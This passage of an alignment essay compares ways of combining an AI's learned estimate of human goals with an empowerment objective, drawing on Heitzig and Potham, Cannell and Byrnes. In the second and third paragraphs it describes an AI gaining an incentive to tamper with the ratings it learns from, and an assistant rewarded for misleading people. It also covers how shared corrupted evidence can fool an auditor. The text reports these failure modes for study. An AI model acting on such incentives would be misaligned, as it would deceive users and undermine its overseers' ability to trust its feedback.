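Heitzig and Potham describe another kind of mixture. The robot would weight each possible goal by the probability that the person has it, instead of counting all goals equally, and would update these probabilities as it learns. Suppose it gives the outcome worth 10 a weight of 0.97 and the other three outcomes 0.01 each. A panel that reliably offers only the good outcome then contributes 0.97 to the sum, and a readable panel with the other three contributes 0.03. If all goals counted equally, the panels would contribute 1 and 3, so the worse panel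 would score higher.

This solves the problem that neutrality created, but it gives the robot a new reason to tamper, because it might be able to raise its score by influencing the ratings or behaviour from which it learns what people want. Users of Claude, for example, gave above-average approval to conversations with a higher potential for disempowerment. If the short-term half of Cannell's mixture learned from such approval, it could reward an assistant for misleading people. The long-term half would discourage this only if the assistant expected the deception to reduce people's power enough later.

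Combining an empowerment score with a task reward can make some failures easier to notice if the two draw on separate evidence. A lunar lander that hovers has a high empowerment score but earns no reward for landing, so an auditor who sees both numbers can tell that something is wrong. If both rely on the same corrupted camera, both can be wrong, and comparing them may not reveal the failure.

The mixture also leaves the distant future to empowerment alone. Cannell defends this by arguing that the values that differ most from empowerment are the most likely to change, so fixing them in advance could be disastrous. Byrnes replies in the comments that these values determine whether people would want that future. He accepts that they may drift but wants them to develop from what people value now, and an AI that used learned values only for the short term would have no reason to protect that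 development.
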